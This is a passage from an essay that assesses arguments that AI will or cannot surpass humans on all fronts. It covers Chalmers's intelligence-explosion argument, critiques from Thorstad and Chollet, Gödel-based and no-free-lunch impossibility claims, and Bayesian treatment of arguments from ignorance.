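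Yudkowsky has the stronger argument, though Chollet's examples do show that engineers have to build more than a brain in a jar. An AI may need something like a body and an upbringing before it can match a nurse or a carpenter. Engineers can supply both, though doing so would be expensive. And if much of human intelligence lies in culture, machines can draw on it too, as language models already do by training on a large share of what people have written.

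### Room above the human brain

The brain evolved under limits that engineers don't face. Energy was scarce, and a baby's head had to be small enough for its mother to give birth. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the brain's components with a computer's, and AI Impacts takes the figures from a summary by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. A neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of metres a second, and optical signals travel about a million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Computers also don't tire, and engineers can copy and edit a program far more easily than a brain.

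These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people would accept. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

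But linear gains are enough to pass human intelligence, which hardly changes. Chess programs improved at a steady rate on the rating scale and overtook the world champion. Thorstad wrote his paper to dispute the claim that machines will become a thousand times more intelligent than people. His evidence counts against that claim, but only weakly against the claim that they will become somewhat more intelligent.

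The best evidence that machines can surpass the human brain comes from tasks on which they already have. Yudkowsky cites DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and reached a vastly superhuman level in three days, although human masters had been building up knowledge of the game for centuries. Nobody has a similar demonstration for tasks such as diplomacy, so believers have to rely on a more general argument. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to come close to an upper limit on intelligence so recently.

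However, people have reached the limit on some tasks. AI Impacts admits that humans can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and that a machine couldn't choose lunch from a menu much better than a person could. It could only do these things faster or more cheaply.

Pinker's point that knowledge needs observation and experiment is a reason to doubt that a better brain would make much difference elsewhere. No amount of reasoning will reveal a new drug's side effects before somebody takes it. But people have to wait for the trial too, and the claim is only that machines will do better than people. A machine could do better by choosing more informative trials or by learning more from the same results, although it could only match people where they have already learned everything the available data can teach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which expects AI to compress a century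 of technological progress into less than a decade, still accepts that research would speed up less in fields with slow or costly experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, than in mathematics or computer science. The need for experiments therefore limits how fast and how far machines could pull ahead. It would preserve a human lead only if people had access to evidence that machines could never get.

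### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers's version of the argument goes further than the four premises, because it ends in superintelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

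1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" within decades. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers had refused to define the three terms in a talk presenting the argument. The published paper does define them, though one definition relies on the gap between a genius and a mouse, which is not a precise measure.

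Chalmers expects AI because he thinks people could copy the brain or repeat evolution's work. To get from there to AI+, he relies on an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it wouldn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. This part of the paper has held up well. In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and today's leading systems come from machine learning.

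The step to AI++ restates Good's intelligence explosion as a mathematical induction. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. It can design a better machine than they could, so it builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first one. The calculation relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in skill at designing intelligent machines.

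He also shows how to make the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. It needs an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If programming ability explodes, every ability that depends on it closely enough will explode too.

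All three steps are qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include disasters, loss of interest and deliberate prevention. Chalmers notes that he can't define a defeater as anything that would prevent superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

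### Diminishing returns to self-improvement

Chollet thinks an intelligence explosion won't happen because the environment, not the brain, currently limits what human intelligence can achieve. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expects intelligence to increase with civilisation and AI, but only linearly. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things like tools. A cleverer machine would have more intelligence at once, but it would gain much of its techne only once it had new laboratories and instruments.

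Thorstad makes the most careful case against an intelligence explosion. Defenders of the idea assume very fast growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims start with a low probability and so need strong evidence. He also gives several reasons to expect the growth to slow.

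One objection is that good ideas become harder to find, much as the easy fish in a pond are caught first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, United States regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent so much more on research. Using AI researchers wouldn't remove the problem, because it comes from the shortage of easy ideas rather than from who is looking for them.

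Bottlenecks can also limit AI progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Chips need energy, factories and minerals, and transistors are already approaching the size of atoms.

Chalmers offered little support for the proportionality thesis. His main evidence was that Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It also concerns Turing's talent for design rather than his intelligence, and many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to invent a computer.

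Chalmers himself regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would then level off about 21% above the people who built the first one, which is far short of an intelligence explosion but still puts them ahead of humans.

### Surpassing people without an explosion

None of the four premises involves machines that improve themselves. If progress went far enough, machines would surpass people even if human engineers did all the work at an ordinary pace. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every Go player without redesigning itself. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" for a program that starts an intelligence explosion, said that the recent progress at Go had involved nothing he would remotely call a seed AI. He now treats self-improvement as only one part of the question of how ability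 grows with resources.

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may meaningfully approach human intelligence, so someone can accept everything he says about growth and still expect machines to overtake people. An intelligence explosion would affect when this happens and whether machines end up slightly ahead of us or as far ahead as we are of mice.

Whether an intelligence explosion has begun is partly an empirical question, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a rough attempt to answer it. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to full automation, as two of the paper's nine authors explain in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI. The paper therefore focuses on a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI would keep speeding up its own progress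 even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

The feedback loop in their model has three links. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1, progress accelerates without outside help. If it is less than 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the acceleration gradually stops.

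Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and estimate that efficiency affects it with an elasticity of 6.5. Multiplying these two figures by the proportional rise in research effort per index point gives a product above 1 only if that rise is more than about 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true rise per point is probably lower.

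Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. At 9% per point, that raises research effort by about 85%, but the loop needs research effort to triple as well. AI is helping to improve AI, but on these figures not enough to keep the acceleration going by itself.

The gap may be closing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short snippets from chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both companies are describing their own products, but Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to increase as models improve. The METR note in July called the calibration "very loose" and said that an extended and rapid acceleration could not be ruled out. The 9% is a reason not to say that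 the explosion has already started, but it is a poor guide to whether one will start next year.

### War, bans and money

Economic incentives give strong support to the premise that AI progress will continue. AI Impacts reasons that superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, and that whoever built it could keep a substantial share of that value, as software companies do now. It calls this step of the argument relatively uncertain, because the social or legal consequences of building such a system might cancel out the rewards.

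Chalmers thought that people's motives were the most likely thing to prevent AI+, or AI more intelligent than humans. Most people might stop wanting it as it approached, or governments might prevent it by law or by force. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop it, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Such competition makes a ban harder to maintain, but not impossible.

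Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion in three years. They also consider whether the economy might grow too slowly to keep paying for AI research.

An obstacle must be permanent to prevent AI from ever surpassing human intelligence. A recession or a ten-year moratorium would only delay it. A nuclear war that permanently ended industrial civilisation would prevent it, and so would a worldwide ban that every later generation kept. Nobody can rule out either by studying computers, so the conclusion must include the qualification "unless something stops it".

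Chalmers concedes that the line between a lack of money and a lack of ability is blurry. Suppose that AI could match the best negotiators only after a training run that cost more than the world produces in a year. One could say that a shortage of money had stopped progress, or that people had never had the ability to build such a system. Believers shouldn't be allowed to blame a lack of money every time a front turns out to be too hard, because that would make the fourth premise empty again.

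### Whether any ability is exempt

The natural way to defend the fifth premise is to apply the other four to one ability at a time. A talent for comforting the bereaved, like a talent for chess, arises from physical processes. Machines can in principle do what those processes do, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had perfected the brain for comforting people but left so much room for improvement at chess.

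This makes it hard to defend a general exemption for humans. But nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, so the premise is false if it means that machines will play every game better than people. As with the wallpaper example, the premise needs to either exclude tasks on which nobody can beat a person or require only a draw.

People also may not build every ability that machines could have. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that improve AI research from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Their feedback loop runs only through the narrow ones. AI could therefore accelerate at programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, while improving slowly at messier work that produces less data. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in all areas.

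Chalmers's partial answer is that a machine good at design doesn't need to be good at comforting people if it can design another machine that is. An ability could therefore lag for a long time and then catch up once AI systems could do the engineering. Someone, human or machine, would still have to want this done and be able to tell good work from bad.

Neither Chalmers nor AI Impacts defends the fifth premise. Chalmers concludes that there is a prima facie case that "a number of interesting cognitive capacities will explode". AI Impacts defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that match people on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them on some. Both conclusions could be true while people remained the best at something very important. The claim that AI will surpass people on all fronts is the least supported part of the argument, even if it's hard to name an ability that would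 be the exception.

### Eventually, if development continues

If the five premises hold and development continues, AI will eventually surpass humans on every front. Few people will be certain of all five. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all five together a chance of about 59%. Without the fifth premise, the figure is about 66%, but the conclusion then covers only intelligence in general.

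The premises also contain no rate of progress, so no date follows from them. Someone could accept every premise and expect machines to overtake us in 2030 or in 2500. Chalmers added "within centuries" himself. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based those estimates on the history of AI and on his view that software was the main obstacle.

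## Attempts to prove that it cannot happen

A proof that machines will never surpass people would end the debate about when they will. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have offered several such proofs. Most start from a real theorem, but the step from the theorem to the conclusion about AI is flawed.

How much a theorem rules out depends on what it limits. Some theorems limit only one method. For example, a neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights can't detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, but a network with two layers can. Other theorems limit every computer. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A few results limit every physical system, including computers and brains.

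Human brains are physical, so any argument that implies no physical system can think as well as a human is unsound. A proof that AI can't surpass people must therefore identify something that brains can do and computers can't, or show that the limit on intelligence is at or near the human level. A quick test of such a proof is whether it would also rule out human brains or AI systems that people already use.

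### What a successful proof looks like

The case against perpetual motion is a successful impossibility result. Suppose an inventor claims that a wheel gives out 100 joules per turn when its owner supplies only 90. The other 10 would have to come from nowhere, which contradicts the conservation of energy. Adding magnets or weights doesn't help, because the argument applies to any design. The law also rests on a vast number of measurements unrelated to inventors' wheels. It passes the test too, since no animal or machine breaks it, and even brains get their energy from food.

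In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim to show that AGI is impossible, and they compare its impossibility to that of perpetual motion. Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) rejects the comparison. It quotes the AI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who observe that well-established physical laws count against perpetual motion, whereas everything known to science seems to allow AGI.

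Even in physics, an impossibility proof can fail because of an assumption that nobody has examined. In 1932 John von Neumann argued that quantum mechanics ruled out "hidden variables", unobserved properties that would fix the results of measurements in advance. According to the standard history, which Artemov (2026) repeats in *Provability of Consistency*, physicists believed von Neumann until John Bell exposed an unjustified assumption in 1966. Grete Hermann had spotted it earlier. Von Neumann's deduction was valid, but because it relied on that assumption, it did not rule out hidden variables.

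### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that machines can't match minds uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer could check every step of a proof. For any formal system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "This sentence can't be proved in this system." A system that proved this sentence would contradict itself, so a system without contradictions can't prove it. The sentence is therefore true, because its unprovability is what it states.

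*Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) uses Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can do everything a mind can do. A machine has a finite number of basic operations and starting assumptions, so a patient person could write out everything it does as proofs in a formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't prove but a person can see is true. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms would produce a different machine with a new Gödel sentence.

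This would be a limit on every computer, but a very small one. Lucas accepted that a machine might outdo people "in nearly all respects" and that the question it couldn't answer was rather trivial. He wanted to show that minds differ from machines, whichever was superior. He even allowed that people might one day build a system complicated enough to answer its own Gödel question, though he would call it a mind and not a machine, so his argument does not rule out superintelligence.

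The argument also assumes that people can always tell whether a system is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Gödel's theorem implies only that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a computer can prove that conditional as well as a person can. To assert the Gödel sentence itself, the person has to know that the system is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls it highly implausible that people can always tell this, and reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

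People don't even know that their own reasoning is consistent. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes and not "set policies", because people withdraw a contradiction once they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But people can withdraw only the contradictions they find. Lucas himself pointed out that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts that Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, in 1879, and that Heawood didn't show it was wrong until eleven years later.

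C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, but he can't consistently assert it. Everyone else can, just as a second machine can prove the first machine's Gödel sentence. If a limit of this kind showed that machines can't match minds, it would also show that Lucas can't match other people.

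Another critic, Paul Benacerraf, argued that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Nobody can write a machine's Gödel sentence without understanding its program, and the program of a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. That may be possible in principle, but today's language models raise a more basic difficulty because their statements contradict each other from one conversation to the next, and so don't form the kind of consistent system that Gödel's theorem covers.

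Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave it a new form in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose some formal system captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion, so she knows that the system is sound. It stays sound if she adds the statement that it captures her reasoning, which is true by assumption. She can therefore see that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. But the enlarged system can't prove that sentence, although it is supposed to contain everything she can work out. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures her reasoning.

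Chalmers thinks the argument is most vulnerable where the mathematician claims to know that her own reasoning is sound. He tried to show that this claim leads to a contradiction. If it does, Penrose has no reason to attribute the contradiction to the assumption that she is a computer. Penrose replied that only a mathematician's "unassailable" beliefs have to be sound, since she can correct mistakes in the rest. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague, because Penrose hadn't explained how to recognise an unassailable belief. Even if Penrose is right, his argument applies only to computers, so it doesn't refute Chalmers's reply about machines that use the brain's own physical processes.

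Gödel himself was more careful, saying in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recognised that his theorem allows either possibility.

Recent work in logic does little to support Lucas's argument. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) discusses Gödel's and Turing's results but expressly doesn't try to separate human reasoning from AI. Artemov says his findings dismantle the Lucas–Penrose argument. He argues that the formula logicians use for the consistency of arithmetic is stronger than what the mathematician David Hilbert originally meant by consistency, and he presents a proof, carried out within arithmetic, that arithmetic is consistent in Hilbert's sense.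 If he is right, a machine can prove its own consistency in at least one sense. But he accepts Gödel's theorem, under which arithmetic still can't prove its own Gödel sentence. The more direct reply to Lucas is still that people don't know they are consistent.

### No free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues against the possibility of superintelligence because getting better at one thing means getting worse at another. In his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he cites David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem. According to the theorem, any search method that does unusually well on one class of problems does worse on others, so all methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

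Suppose each of three boxes contains either one coin or nothing, and a searcher may open two. Ann and Ben both open the left box first. If it contains a coin, Ann opens the middle box next and Ben opens the right one. If it is empty, Ann opens the right box and Ben opens the middle one.

| Boxes with a coin | Ann finds | Ben finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 |
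| Middle and right | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Left and right | 1 | 2 |
| Left and middle | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Over all eight arrangements, Ann and Ben do equally well, and no other way of choosing two boxes would do better. But if whoever hides the coins uses only two arrangements, "left and middle" and "right", Ann finds three coins across the two and Ben finds one.

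The theorem limits AI only if AI will face every possible problem equally often. The real world is more like the one in which Ann wins, because it contains regularities that a good method can exploit. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, a type of neural network whose structure is thought to suit natural images. These networks have no advantage on average across all possible patterns of pixels, most of which look like static, but people want them to recognise photographs.

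The theorem also applies to brains. A chess grandmaster searches no better than someone who picks at random when results are averaged over every possible problem. If the theorem ruled out broad superiority, it would rule out human superiority over other animals. One of Hoel's readers made this point by noting that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

Hoel knows that the theorem ignores how likely each problem is, so he bases his case on a broader principle drawn from evolution. No single organism could tolerate heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive hardship better than a tardigrade, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks a mind superior at everything is just as impossible.

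His reader replied that trade-offs constrain only a system that is already near the limit of what is possible, and people may be far from that limit. The speed of light is a limit too, but a machine can still move far faster than a runner. As with Kelly's point about trade-offs, an AI system only has to beat people, not every specialist. Hoel has since written that he expects human-equivalent AI within his lifetime, though he still considers true superintelligence impossible.

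*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a more modest conclusion on similar grounds. It defines AGI relative to a range of tasks and a budget of resources, and concludes that it is incoherent to call a system generally intelligent without specifying the tasks. It adds that this is not an argument against progress in AI. Human intelligence is also general only relative to tasks and resources, and the claim that AI will outthink humans on all fronts does specify the tasks, namely the ones people do.

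### Brains as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the brain's complexity. They hold that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being. Their latest restatement, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), relies on the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

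To show how a process can fail to be ergodic, they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is equally likely to grow by 50% or shrink by 40%. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has only £90. Almost everyone who keeps playing eventually loses nearly all their money, so a forecast based on the average would mislead them.

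Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic. The usual guarantees of machine learning hold only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Since life keeps producing new kinds of cases, they infer that no training can give a machine general intelligence.

The argument shows that a good score in training does not guarantee success in new conditions. But a system can succeed without a guarantee, as people do. A nurse who moves to a country with different diseases and customs has no proof that her experience will apply there, yet she usually copes. Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so they accept that a physical system can do this, and they need a further reason why a computer can't.

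Their reason is that a computer would need a model of the brain. To simulate a brain from the laws of physics, engineers would have to know the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody knows how to measure all that. But this limits only one method, copying a brain particle by particle. Evolution produced brains without a model, and engineers train language models without first writing down how people produce sentences.

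Rapaport similarly distinguishes emulating a brain, down to its inner workings, from simulating it, which means getting the same results in some other way. AGI needs only the results, and only within the range that people achieve. When discussing self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport would compare the total number of serious accidents that these cars cause with the number that human drivers cause.

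He also finds that the book uses "cannot" to mean both that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems and that no such method could exist. The book's evidence supports the first claim, but its conclusion depends on the second. Landgrebe and Smith reply that finding the method would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg have ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. Turing, by contrast, derived a contradiction from the assumption that a program for his problem existed, so no future discovery can supply one.

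The argument is also hard to reconcile with existing AI systems. The book, as Rapaport quotes it, says it is impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network whose replies would suit "any given conversation when taken as a whole". Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They fail if "any" means every conversation without exception, but so do people, who sometimes misunderstand each other. In their 2026 article, Landgrebe and Smith call language models partial models of a complex system and describe them as very effective for writing software if people review the output carefully. They don't show where partial models must stop improving, or why that point must be below the human level.

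### Learning human behaviour from examples

Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer an argument closer to a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), they claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no computer could solve large cases. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

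Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples of situations and of what people do in them. She has to use these to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than random guessing would. They argue that no efficient method can do this reliably, because it would also solve a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, each example is a string of zeros and ones followed by one more digit. Either a short, efficient program can predict the last digit every time, or no short program can do much better than chance, and the solver has to find out which.

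Guerzhoy identifies a gap in this argument. The link between the two problems holds only if Dr Ingenia's method can learn from any examples that a computer can efficiently generate, including the deliberately unpredictable output of cryptographic functions. Human behaviour has far more structure (chess players, for instance, make legal moves), so a method could learn it well and still fail at the intractable problem. The theorem shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program can produce, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

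He also applies the argument to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by replacing human behaviour with the photographs' labels. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would show that no computer can learn to classify those pictures, although a neural network did so in 2012. It would even show that computers can't learn to tell light images from dark ones.

A defender could reply that people can carry out scrambling procedures themselves, so human behaviour does include the unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that examples that include the intermediate steps may be much easier to learn from. If the steps are hidden, the task becomes unnatural. Neither a machine nor a human could learn to predict a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once.

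Children also learn human behaviour partly from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children start with a great deal of structure from evolution. That is plausible, but engineers can also build structure into a learning system. Guerzhoy calls such built-in preferences inductive biases and thinks a repaired proof would have to deal with them. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and perhaps nobody will ever find the right biases.

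Even a repaired proof would limit only one method, learning to behave like people from examples of their behaviour. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without studying their games. It is harder to see how a machine could become good at comforting people without examples of how they react, so a repaired proof might matter more on some fronts than others.

### Proofs that language models must make mistakes

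Some recent proofs concern hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a model can have one desirable property only by compromising others. The paper compares these results to Gödel's theorems only as a historical analogy and states that they do not have the same scope.

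Any system that has to answer yes or no will get some questions wrong. One example is "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If the system answers "yes", it is wrong because it didn't answer "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because it did. Better hardware or training won't help, and the only way to avoid a mistake is to refuse to answer. The same is true of people, so a proof of this kind doesn't distinguish computers from brains.

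A theorem about unavoidable errors would show that AI cannot surpass people only if surpassing them required perfection. A system that misdiagnosed one patient in a thousand would be better than a doctor who misdiagnosed one in twenty, unless its rare mistakes were much more dangerous. A hospital choosing between them would need to know how often each makes mistakes and how serious those mistakes are, and it could not learn either from a proof that both must sometimes err.

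## Whether the absence of a proof is evidence

Every attempt to prove superintelligence impossible has failed so far, and some believers take this as support for their side. Sceptics reason in a similar way when they point out that nobody has proved that superintelligence will come, or that nobody has ever seen it. Three different things are missing:

1. A proof that superintelligence is impossible.
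2. A proof that it will come.
3. Superintelligence itself, at least as Bostrom defines it.

Each absence is evidence about something, but they bear on different claims, and most of the evidence is very weak.

### When an argument from ignorance works

People who argue from ignorance infer that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam* treats this as normally a fallacy, yet scientists argue this way all the time. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares someone who believes in ghosts because nobody has proved there aren't any with someone who thinks a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The first argument is hopeless, but the second may be good if researchers have tested the drug properly.

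In *Arguments from Ignorance*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1995) discusses both respectable uses of these arguments in everyday conversation and abuses such as the Salem witch trials. As Stephens (2011) explains in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Walton holds that a good argument from ignorance has an extra premise: if the claim were true, we would have evidence for it. One of Walton's examples is a traveller who wants to know whether the 13:00 train from King's Cross to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. If the timetable doesn't list Hatfield, she can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop.

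"Nobody has proved superintelligence impossible, so it's possible" has the same form as the argument about ghosts. Hahn and colleagues show that even arguments of this form can be reasonable. Suppose you ask the organiser of an office picnic whether Smith is coming, and he says Smith hasn't said he isn't. That answer is worthless if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but it means Smith is coming if everybody has, and in between, the more people have replied, the more confident you can be. When 72 Cardiff University students rated arguments of this form from 0 to 10, the average was about 3.4, but an argument about a book that a library catalogue did not list as absent averaged 6.2.

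To treat the lack of a disproof as evidence that superintelligence is possible, believers must assume that if it were impossible, somebody would have proved it by now. That assumption requires our knowledge of what is impossible to be nearly complete, and it seems to have large gaps.

For the absence of a proof to be evidence, somebody must also have looked for one. Stephens points out that a lack of reported side effects is no evidence that a drug is safe if nobody has tested for them. The missing impossibility proof meets this condition, because philosophers have been looking for one at least since Lucas published his argument in 1961.

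### How much a missing observation counts

Walton's extra premise usually holds only with some probability. For example, a bear that visits a cabin in the snow will probably leave tracks, but it may not. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, covers such cases. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4.

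odds after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Say the cabin's owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a bear came last night. If one came, she has an 80% chance of finding marks that look like bear tracks. If none came, the chance is 10%, perhaps because of a large dog. Finding such marks has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8, and raises her probability to 89%. Finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and lowers it to 18%.

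The absence of tracks had to lower it. Writing H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the laws of probability require that

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Her probability before looking is the average of the two probabilities she might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is. She had a 45% chance of finding tracks, and 45% of 89% plus 55% of 18% comes to 50%. If finding tracks would raise her probability, not finding them must lower it. Yudkowsky used this derivation to argue against the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, in a passage that Econlib quotes.

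How far her probability falls depends on how likely she was to find E. On hard, bare ground, she might have a 5% chance of finding tracks if a bear came and a 1% chance if none did. Finding tracks would still be good evidence, raising her probability from 50% to 83%, but finding none would lower it only to 49%.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose work Stephens cites, applied the same reasoning to fossils in 2009. If two species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, creatures intermediate between them must once have lived. Finding a fossil of one would be strong evidence that the species share an ancestor. Failing to find one is evidence against it, but usually weak evidence, because few animals fossilise and people have dug up only some of those that did. Sober measured the strength of the evidence with the likelihood ratio, which can be large for finding a fossil and very close to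 1 for not finding one.

The slogan also confuses evidence with proof, as John D. Cook (2011) complains. We believe that dodos are extinct because nobody has seen one for three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence but not proof. Scientists believed for similar reasons that the coelacanth, a fish they knew only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938.

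### The missing proof of impossibility

Suppose there are 200 worlds, and people could build superintelligence in 100 of them but never in the other 100. Someone who doesn't know which kind of world she lives in starts with a 50% probability that superintelligence is possible. Suppose also that in 5 of the 100 worlds where it is impossible, somebody has proved this by now. Nobody has found such a proof in our world, so ours isn't one of those 5. Superintelligence is possible in 100 of the remaining 195 worlds, so the probability rises to about 51%.

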